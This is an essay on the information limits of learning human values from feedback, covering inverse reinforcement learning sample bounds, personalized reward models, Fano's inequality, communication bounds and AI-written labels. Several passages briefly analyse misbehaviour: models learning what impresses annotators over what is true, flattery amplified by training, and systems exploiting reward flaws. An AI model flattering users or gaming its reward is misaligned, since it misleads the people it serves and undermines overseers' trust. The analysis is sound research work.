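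Commenters dispute how simple the machinery is. Animals regulated hunger and reproduction long before they had complex brains, and genes could connect newer learning systems to those older ones. In imprinting, a young animal relies on a crude innate detector until it learns what its parent looks like, and then a learned detector takes over.

Either way, a small genome doesn't imply a short description of an adult's values, because people also learn from experience:

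length of values ≤ length of innate machinery + length of experience.

(This leaves out a constant for the program that combines the two.) The second term could be large. A child with the same genes would have grown up with different values in the Stone Age, and at Zheng and Meister's rough limit of 10 bits a second, twenty years of waking life would supply about 4 billion bits.

The genome therefore limits how much a learner needs to know only if the learner also has the experience, and enough computing power to work out its effects. The LessWrong post on Kolmogorov complexity describes a hypothetical simulation of whole societies of people from their DNA, which would take an absurd amount of computation. A language model starts with a vast number of written accounts of what people have wanted and why, which is more practical.

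### Ten features or a thousand

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, another LessWrong post, argues that machines can learn human values only if those values depend on a few underlying quantities. On this view, evolution routed motivation through a few narrow channels so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. People's inconsistency would then be a sign that their values have been compressed, which would make those values easier to learn.

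The post takes its numbers from research on learning from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. For driving, these might include whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Their algorithm will probably perform almost as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

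m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward and δ is the chance of missing that target. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so γ = 0.99 means looking roughly 100 steps ahead. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives the first two rows:

| Setting | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
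| γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| γ = 0.99, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |

Having 10 features instead of 1,000 cuts the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 177, which the post rounds to 200. The post concludes that values with 1,000 dimensions would be hopeless to learn, because it would take at least 20 billion demonstrations.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many demonstrations suffice, and a learner might manage with far fewer. The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but at γ = 0.99 the total reward can reach 100, so the tolerance is 0.1%. The last row uses a true 10% tolerance, which makes every figure 10,000 times smaller. Neither correction changes the ratio between the figures for 10 and 1,000 features.

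The post also makes the testable prediction that, if values have about ten dimensions, a learner's predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly and then begin to level off after about 150 comparisons. A rough count of bits supports that figure, since specifying ten weights to one of 32 levels each takes 50 bits, or about 140 comparisons at 0.36 bits each.

Those 50 bits are enough only for a learner that already understands the features. In the comments, one reader cites experiments in which training a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful advice, apparently through one or a few directions in its internal activity. This might suggest that the model's idea of goodness is simple. Another commenter replies that a model probably has only a few directions for "elephant" too, but you couldn't explain elephants to an alien with a single 16-bit number. The direction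 works because the rest of the model already represents what elephants are. The first reader accepts this and points out that a model of 8 billion parameters stores its whole understanding of goodness, along with everything else it knows, in about 8 gigabytes, so that understanding takes at most about 64 billion bits.

### Pointing to a concept the learner already has

The exchange about elephants separates the information needed to build a concept from the information needed to pick it out. If a trained model already has a million concepts and one of them is what people mean by good behaviour, picking it out takes about 20 bits when all are equally likely, and fewer if the model already gives that one a higher probability. On this view, pretraining on human writing has supplied nearly all the information, and feedback only has to identify the right concept.

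A model may have no single concept of human values to point to. People care about things the model has concepts for, such as other people and trees, but how they trade these off may not match any concept it has learned. If it does have one, it has to act on that concept as well as represent it.

A harder problem is that other concepts may fit the feedback almost as well as the intended one. Suppose a learner is deciding between "people want true answers" and "people want answers that seem true to them". Choosing between them takes one bit. But if they predict different choices in one pair of answers in a hundred, and each such pair carries 0.36 bits, the average comparison carries 0.0036 bits about which is right, so the learner would need at least 280 comparisons. If annotators can't recognise false answers in those pairs, the learner can't tell the two concepts apart from any number of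 comparisons.

A learner therefore needs enough bits, and those bits also have to be about values. A learner given a million choices could learn in great detail what impresses annotators rather than what they value. A high channel capacity doesn't guarantee that the receiver can use what gets through, because capacity is only an upper limit. For example, two people with no common language could talk for hours on a perfect phone line and learn very little from each other.

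### Fitting a reward model to one person

Researchers have measured how much information a trained model needs to adapt to one person. Ordinary reward models can't adapt to individuals because they average opposing tastes, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base functions:

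rᵢ(x, y) = Σ λᵢⱼ φⱼ(x, y).

Here x is the question and y is the answer. The base functions φⱼ come from many people's choices, so a new user's comparisons only have to determine the weights λᵢⱼ. Ten to twenty well-chosen comparisons were enough to estimate them.

They tested this on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers 30 times. The first 15 choices set the weights. In the other 15, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to the standard one from GPT-4o 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). At 0.36 bits each, 15 comparisons carry 5.4 bits, which could identify one of about 40 equally likely types of user.

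The base functions in that experiment came from users simulated by a language model. Each user had two traits, drawn from seven attributes such as length, and each attribute had two opposite versions. That makes 84 possible users, so log₂ 84 = 6.4 bits fully describe one. In tests on simulated users, personalised answers beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. This looks like the early plateau that the LessWrong post predicted, but with only 6.4 bits to learn about each user, there was hardly anything left to learn.

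Shenfeld and colleagues also used the PRISM dataset, which has more varied users, and found little benefit from more than six base functions. This may be due to a shortage of data, since they allowed only 40 answers per user and each extra function adds a weight to estimate from the same answers. Most of the preferences also came from AI judges.

PRISM's participants also wrote instructions describing how they wanted a model to behave, so the same dataset allowed a comparison with written feedback. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the reward method after five comparisons. This is surprising, because a written description would seem to convey more than five comparisons do. However, AI judges again stood in for the participants, and the base functions came from similarly simulated choices.

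Other methods divide the work in the same way. *LoRe* (2025) learns its base functions from earlier users and estimates only the weights for new ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports that a few dozen pairs ranked by a new user were enough. In all of these methods, the new user's answers are used only to estimate how that person differs from others. A value that everyone shares, such as not wanting a chatbot to recommend poison, does not add weights, even if describing it takes many words.

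Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for the dimensions of preference without knowing who had made each choice. They took 550,000 pairs of answers, some judged by people and some by AI, and subtracted a model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. They found the directions in which these differences varied most, which numbered 2,048 for the smaller model.

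The first direction alone picked the better answer 73.5% of the time on RewardBench, about as often as a reward score trained on the same data (73.3%). Most of the top 100 directions that performed well were among the first 40. Some were much better than the trained score at judging particular qualities. One picked the more humorous answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the trained score. The researchers chose the best of 100 directions for each quality, using as few as about 80 examples, but luck alone would have produced an accuracy of only about 64%.

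These are dimensions of a model's representation of text. They show that a few dozen numbers can capture preferences the model already represents, but not how many dimensions human values have. A rare but vital concern would account for very little of the variation in 550,000 ordinary chatbot answers.

### How few bits change a trained model's behaviour

Pretraining also greatly reduces the information a model needs to perform a new task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a language model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. They cite earlier work in which 1,000 examples taught a pretrained model to follow instructions well, and methods that train less than 1% of a model's parameters.

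Such methods were compared by turning each into a program and measuring its length in bits, including any examples or weights it contained but not the model itself or standard software libraries. Prompts gave the shortest useful programs, compressed training examples gave longer ones, and added weights gave the longest.

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, shorter than a page of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations. The best results for following instructions required slightly over 10 million bits.

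Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the size of the finished program, and finding it took large sets of worked examples and many trials with different settings. At 0.36 bits each, about 12,000 comparisons would carry 4,358 bits, but annotators can't set the bits of a program by choosing between answers. The tasks also have answers or standards that a computer can check, and none tests what people value.

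The length also rises steeply with the required score. Raising Olmo3-32B's mathematics score from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as many as the first program. If values are as fragile as Yudkowsky believes, a very short program could get most cases right and still leave out what matters most.

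## Whether value specification has a throughput ceiling

A slow channel can deliver a long message given enough time. Human judgment therefore limits how well AI systems can learn people's values only if, at some point, more judgments stop helping. Cao uses a theorem about guessing from limited information to argue that such a point exists.

### Fano's inequality

Suppose a learner has to pick a person's true set of values from M equally likely possibilities. Whatever method it uses,

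probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M,

where I is the mutual information, in bits, between the true values and the learner's guess. This is Fano's inequality. In plain words, a learner that is nearly always right must have received nearly as many bits as it takes to single out one possibility.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the reasoning with two questions. Someone who has seen the learner's guess could first ask whether it is right, which takes at most 1 bit to answer. If it is wrong, they then ask which of the other possibilities is true, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The uncertainty remaining after the guess is therefore at most 1 + (probability of error) × log₂ M. It also equals log₂ M − I, and rearranging gives Fano's inequality.

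With about a million possibilities (2²⁰) and 10 bits received, the learner must be wrong at least 1 − 11/20 = 45% of the time. If 1,024 of the possibilities are close enough to any guess, log₂ M falls from 20 to 10, and the inequality no longer implies any errors. Xing's theorem about inattentive judges is a version of the same inequality.

### Cao's error floor

Let C be the smaller of the two capacities in Cao's model, one for forming a judgment and one for expressing it, averaged over contexts. Cao imagines M possible sets of values, each with an action that suits it. Acting on the wrong set costs at least L, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any learner,

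average loss ≥ L × [1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M].

Cao uses natural logarithms, so log 2 appears in place of the 1. With 2²⁰ possible sets and L = 1, the loss is at least 82% for a response that carries 2.6 bits, the average limit for identifying tones and lines, and at least 93% for a comparison that carries 0.36 bits.

The floor is much lower when a mistake adds little loss. In Cao's ranking example, the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Two rankings of ten items may differ in only one of 45 pairs, so L is 1/45. At 2.6 bits, the theorem's floor is then only 1.9%, although a random ranking gets half the pairs wrong on average.

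The formula does not include the number of labels. Cao concludes that, for a given capacity and complexity of values, "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". Lowering the loss to 10% in the example with 2²⁰ sets would require a capacity of at least 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 bits.

### More labels do lower the floor

The learner in Cao's theorem sees one response and then has to act. It may have trained on millions of earlier responses, but each concerned a different target, drawn independently of the current one. The theorem's conclusion is correct in that setting, but in ordinary training many labels bear on the same values.

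Scarlett and Cevher prove that if the noise in each answer is independent once the values are fixed, the information in m answers is at most the sum of the information in each. This holds even when the learner picks each question in light of earlier answers. For m labels about the same values, the floor becomes

L × [1 − (mC + 1) / log₂ M].

The 17 bits that looked out of reach for one response could then come from as few as 48 comparisons at 0.36 bits each.

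This is still only a lower limit on the error. To check whether a real method can get below Cao's floor, suppose a person's values consist of 20 independent yes-or-no wishes, so there are 2²⁰ possible sets. Each answer about a wish is right 84% of the time and carries 0.36 bits. The learner asks about every wish equally often and takes the majority answer for each. It counts as wrong if it gets any wish wrong.

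| Answers from the same person | Sum of the information in each (bits) | Minimum error by Fano's inequality | Error of the majority method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 93% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 59% | 97% |
| 100 | 36 | none | 48% |
| 220 | 79 | none | 7% |

With 220 answers, the error is far below the 93% that Cao's formula gives for a capacity of 0.36 bits. The sums in the last two rows exceed the 20 bits to be learned because repeated answers convey some of the same information.

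Cao's own algebra allows for this. One proposition limits the information a learner can hold about m targets to m times C, plus whatever the contexts reveal. The proof assigns each label a new target, and Cao notes that the equalities become upper limits if the targets depend on one another. Cao doesn't apply that case to the claim about more labels.

The same change affects Cao's upper limit on the loss, which is the loss on the training data plus

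√[(B + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

B measures how far training has moved the learner from its starting point, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. With fresh targets, Cao's limit on B grows in proportion to m, so the extra term never shrinks to zero. The part of B that concerns values can't exceed ln M when values are shared, which is 13.9 for 2²⁰ sets. At 10,000 labels, that part adds about 0.03 to the loss.

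Cao's conclusion does hold in some cases. If a company asks each of a million users one question, it learns what they have in common but almost nothing about each user's peculiarities. Similarly, if a person's wishes about different medicines were unrelated, any number of labels about aspirin would reveal nothing about insulin. The floor also assumes that the learner considers all M sets equally likely. A trained model that has narrowed the possibilities to eight sets needs only 3 bits, and a single 2.6-bit response then leaves no floor.

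### Limits that more labels do not remove

Cao divides what a learner gets from its labels into information about values and information about everything else the labels reflect, such as annotators' habits. Once the learner has extracted all the value information in the labels, further training can only fit the rest. Cao offers this as a possible explanation for why some chatbots flatter their users. The objection above doesn't refute this idea, because some value information is missing from the labels no matter how many there are.

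Judges can't see some distinctions. Suppose that only 16 of the 20 wishes affect people's answers, because the other four concern flaws that nobody notices. Unlimited labels would still leave 16 equally likely sets of values, and a learner that picked one would be wrong 94% of the time. Fano's inequality guarantees only that the error is at least 15% here, so the lowest achievable error can be much higher than the inequality's bound. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) points out that people find it hard to evaluate complex behaviour by systems that outperform them, which could make such unnoticed flaws more common.

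Judges can also share a bias, such as overrating answers that sound confident. In a simple normal model, the true worth of an answer has a variance of 1, each judge's own error has a variance of 1, and the error they all share has a variance of 0.25.

| Judges who score the same answer | Information with independent errors only (bits) | Information with a shared error as well (bits) |
|---|---|---|
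| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 6.64 | 1.16 |

The right-hand column stops at 1.16 bits. A learner that knew how the bias worked could correct for it, but it can't infer this from the scores alone. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which raters tended to reward flattering answers and training amplified the tendency.

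Finally, values can change while developers measure them, so a learner must receive bits fast enough to keep up, as well as enough bits in total. Suppose a yes-or-no wish has a 10% chance of reversing each year. A perfect record of it carries 0.53 bits about the person's present wish after one year, 0.32 after two and 0.08 after five. A million extra labels from the original date would not help. Keeping up with 1,000 such wishes takes about 470 bits a year, or at least 1,300 comparisons at 0.36 bits each. At the earlier estimate of 1.8 minutes per comparison, that is about 40 hours a year.

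### Many people and many objectives

So far the labels have described one set of values. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication a group needs to reach approximate agreement. The group has N agents, some people and some AI systems, who start with different beliefs. For each of K objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy, they exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε. In RLHF, the messages are ratings, comparisons and safety flags.

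Nayebi's most general result is that, in the worst case, the agents must exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

K × N² × log(1/ε),

even if they all reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), contains the proof. Each agent holds a private number, and all must agree on a scaled version of the sum. With ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure allowed, two agents must exchange at least 5.6 bits. Nayebi then multiplies this minimum by the number of pairs and the number of objectives, which gives about 14 million bits for 1,000 agents and five objectives.

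But one message can serve many pairs of agents. In Nayebi's example, each agent could round its own number and announce it to everyone in 6 bits. Any two agents would then have the same information about everyone else, so their estimates would differ by less than 0.01, and only because their own two numbers were rounded. Across all agents and all five objectives, this takes 30,000 bits. The example therefore supports a bit count that grows in proportion to the number of agents, but not one that grows with its square.

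The amount of communication required becomes impractical only when there are enormously many objectives, such as one for each possible situation. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a small set of priorities. In the proof, however, the objectives are unrelated, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. People's values are more connected, as the earlier example of flu and vaccination showed. RLHF also doesn't require annotators to agree with one another. The system has to learn what they want, and developers have to decide how to combine their preferences.

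Nayebi proves a stronger bound for a narrower class of conversations, in which agents first build a shared set of beliefs in a particular way and each message shifts the odds only gradually. In these conversations, the communication required also grows with D, the number of situations the agents can distinguish. D can be very large, since a hundred independent yes-or-no details make 2¹⁰⁰ situations. But a learner that generalises from details to situations doesn't have to settle each situation separately.

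The result about rare events is closer to real training. Agents with limited computing power that sample cases at random may need about a million samples to find a disagreement that affects one case in a million. Nayebi infers that systems will always find some flaw in their reward to exploit if the space of situations is large enough, and recommends concentrating oversight on the most dangerous situations. Writing a rule about medicine doses is one way to do this.

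### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo and colleagues argue that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, remain practical to train, and withstand manipulation and changing conditions. They call this the alignment trilemma. In their example, annotators in San Francisco find an answer helpful because it is direct, while annotators in Tokyo find it harmful because it is impolite. Collecting both views makes the data look noisy, and the usual remedies for noise shift the system back towards the majority's view.

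"The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment: Formalizing the RLHF Trilemma" argues that alignment by human feedback can't be representative, robust and computationally tractable all at once. It says that current projects collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, whereas global representation needs 10 million to 100 million. It also says that the number of operations needed to combine representation with robustness doubles with each added dimension of context. This is a position paper that states the trilemma informally and sketches the proof instead of giving it in full. It accepts that worst-case reasoning may overstate the samples and computation required.

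The formal definition of representativeness requires only that the system's estimate of a policy's average value to the population be within ε of the truth. If people can rate a policy accurately from 0 to 1, the average rating from a random sample of about 38,000 people will be within 0.01 of the population average 99.9% of the time, however large the population is. Doing this for a million policies at once takes about 107,000 people. An accurate average can still hide a minority that the policy treats badly, so a fairer test would measure each group separately. For 1,000 groups, that takes 38 million people, which is within Sahoo and colleagues' range. But the number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of groups, which is far slower than exponential growth.

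The paper's estimates of the computation required range from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵¹ operations. A single modern AI chip can perform 10¹⁶ operations in seconds, while 10⁵¹ is out of reach for any computer. The right figure depends on how many dimensions of context a system has to treat separately, which the paper doesn't measure.

The practical criticism is stronger than the theorem. Developers often choose annotators who agree with one another, or give more weight to those who do. This makes the labels more consistent by removing some people's values, as in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied. More labels from the same pool would not bring those values back. Sahoo and colleagues suggest starting from a core of about 30 values based on human rights, building separate modules for regional norms, and asking more questions where people disagree.

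### A budget for a million comparisons

At 0.36 bits each, a million comparisons carry at most 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes. At one bit per letter, that is about as much information as an 80,000-word novel. Collecting the comparisons would take 30,000 hours at 1.8 minutes each, or a year's work for about 15 people.

Most published datasets are smaller. One of the larger ones labelled entirely by people is the image dataset in *CropReward* (2026), where annotators compared different crops of the same photograph.

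| Dataset | Comparisons | Most they can carry at 0.36 bits each | Kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries compared for Scheurer and colleagues | 5,000 | 1,800 bits | 0.2 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 14,600 bits | 1.8 |
| Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed | 57,477 | 20,700 bits | 2.6 |
| CropReward | 106,995 | 38,500 bits | 4.8 |
| Pairs that Luo and colleagues analysed, some judged by AI | 550,000 | 198,000 bits | 25 |

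The real totals are lower because labels share information. If three people judge every pair, their answers together carry 0.71 bits instead of 1.08, so a million labels yield at most about 236,000 bits. Labels on different pairs also share information. The cropping dataset has 15 versions of each photograph, and its size matches all 105 possible pairs for 1,019 photographs. Even without mistakes, the 105 comparisons for a photograph could only reveal the order of its 15 versions, which takes at most about 40 bits.

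The overlap is greatest when a few underlying quantities determine all the answers. Suppose someone's choices depend on ten weights. Once the learner has a rough estimate of them, doubling the number of labels reduces the uncertainty in each weight by a factor of √2, a gain of half a bit per weight, or five bits in total. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million takes about ten doublings, so the extra 999,000 comparisons add only about 50 bits. The yield is low because the learner comes to know the ten weights very precisely, which leaves little more to learn from such questions.

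Whether 45 kilobytes is enough depends on what the learner already knows. The longest descriptions of human values in the previous section are thousands of times larger, but adapting a reward model to one person took only a few bits.

### Labels written by AI systems

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers have AI models write labels instead. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model compares two answers, often with written principles to follow, and developers train on its choices as if a person had made them.

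By the data processing inequality, these labels can't contain more information about a group's values than the labelling model has from its training, its instructions and any examples of the group's judgments. They can still be very useful because they apply that information to cases nobody has judged. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, calls generative models "label amplifiers" that extend a small core of human work.

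Makrehchi also examines a scheme in which a computer tries every possible labelling of a large unlabelled set and keeps the one that gives the best results on a small set that people have labelled. With 1,000 unlabelled items and two possible labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, far too many to search. Even if a computer could search them all, a hundred yes-or-no human labels carry at most 100 bits, so at least 900 of the 1,000 bits needed to pick one labelling would have to come from the model's own assumptions.

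*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports how often AI labels match human ones on 1,000 test items per task. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, which scored each answer separately in one format and chose between two answers in the other. The researchers averaged its choices over both orders of the answers, because models can favour one position. The bits measure how much information an AI label gives about the human label, assuming each of the two answers wins equally often.

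| Task | Agreement when scoring | Bits | Agreement when choosing | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79% | 0.26 | 73% | 0.16 |
| Helpfulness | 74% | 0.18 | 68% | 0.10 |
| Harmlessness | 82% | 0.31 | 60% | 0.03 |

The labelling format mattered a lot, especially for harmlessness. Llama 3, an earlier model, produced no usable result on that task because its safety training caused too many invalid judgments.

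For summaries, the 79% agreement is at least as high as the 73% to 77% between people in OpenAI's study. Any consistent judge that knew the shared view could match individual annotators more often than they match each other, so this doesn't mean that the model understands people's values better than people do.

Good AI labels also reduce how much information human labels can add. Suppose a learner already has an AI label that predicts the human choice between two summaries 79% of the time. The human choice then has 0.74 bits of entropy left, of which about 0.64 is noise if the person picks the better summary 84% of the time. That leaves only 0.10 bits of new value information per comparison, so a million human comparisons would give this learner at most about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes.

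According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites work suggesting that many of the gains from AI feedback come from using a much stronger model as the judge. In that case the student model acquires some of the judge's skill, which is different from learning more about what people want. The same survey reports that basic RLAIF sometimes made answers less harmful but also less correct.

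It describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the second half as a formula:

AI reward = true reward + δ(x),

where δ(x) is a systematic error, such as a taste for long or confident answers. People share biases too, as the table of shared errors showed, so the contrast is one of degree.

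For example, suppose an AI judge labels 90% of pairs correctly and always makes the same mistakes on the rest, while each person is right 84% of the time with independent errors. One AI label is then more accurate than one human label. But a majority vote of three people is right 93% of the time and a majority vote of eleven 99.6%, whereas asking the AI judge again never raises its accuracy above 90%.

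Developers can combine human and AI labels by using the scarce human labels to find and correct the AI judge's errors. About 1,500 human labels on randomly chosen pairs are enough to measure a 20% disagreement rate to within two percentage points. If the disagreements mostly involve long answers, the developer can adjust 100,000 AI labels to correct for that. All the human information in the adjustment comes from the 1,500 human labels, which carry at most 540 bits, but it affects every label in the set.

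Several recent projects divide labelling between people and AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human-verified labels to guide large-scale labelling by AI. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) assigns people a limited number of selected comparisons and leaves the rest to AI. For the cropping dataset, five AI judges voted on each pair, and their agreement determined how many people would judge it. The annotators didn't see the votes and supplied all the final labels.

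If people mainly judge the pairs on which AI judges disagree, they can miss errors that all the AI judges share. For example, if every model prefers the confident answer, the vote is unanimous and the pair looks easy. People should therefore also judge a random sample of the unanimous pairs, as with the steps of an agent's work.
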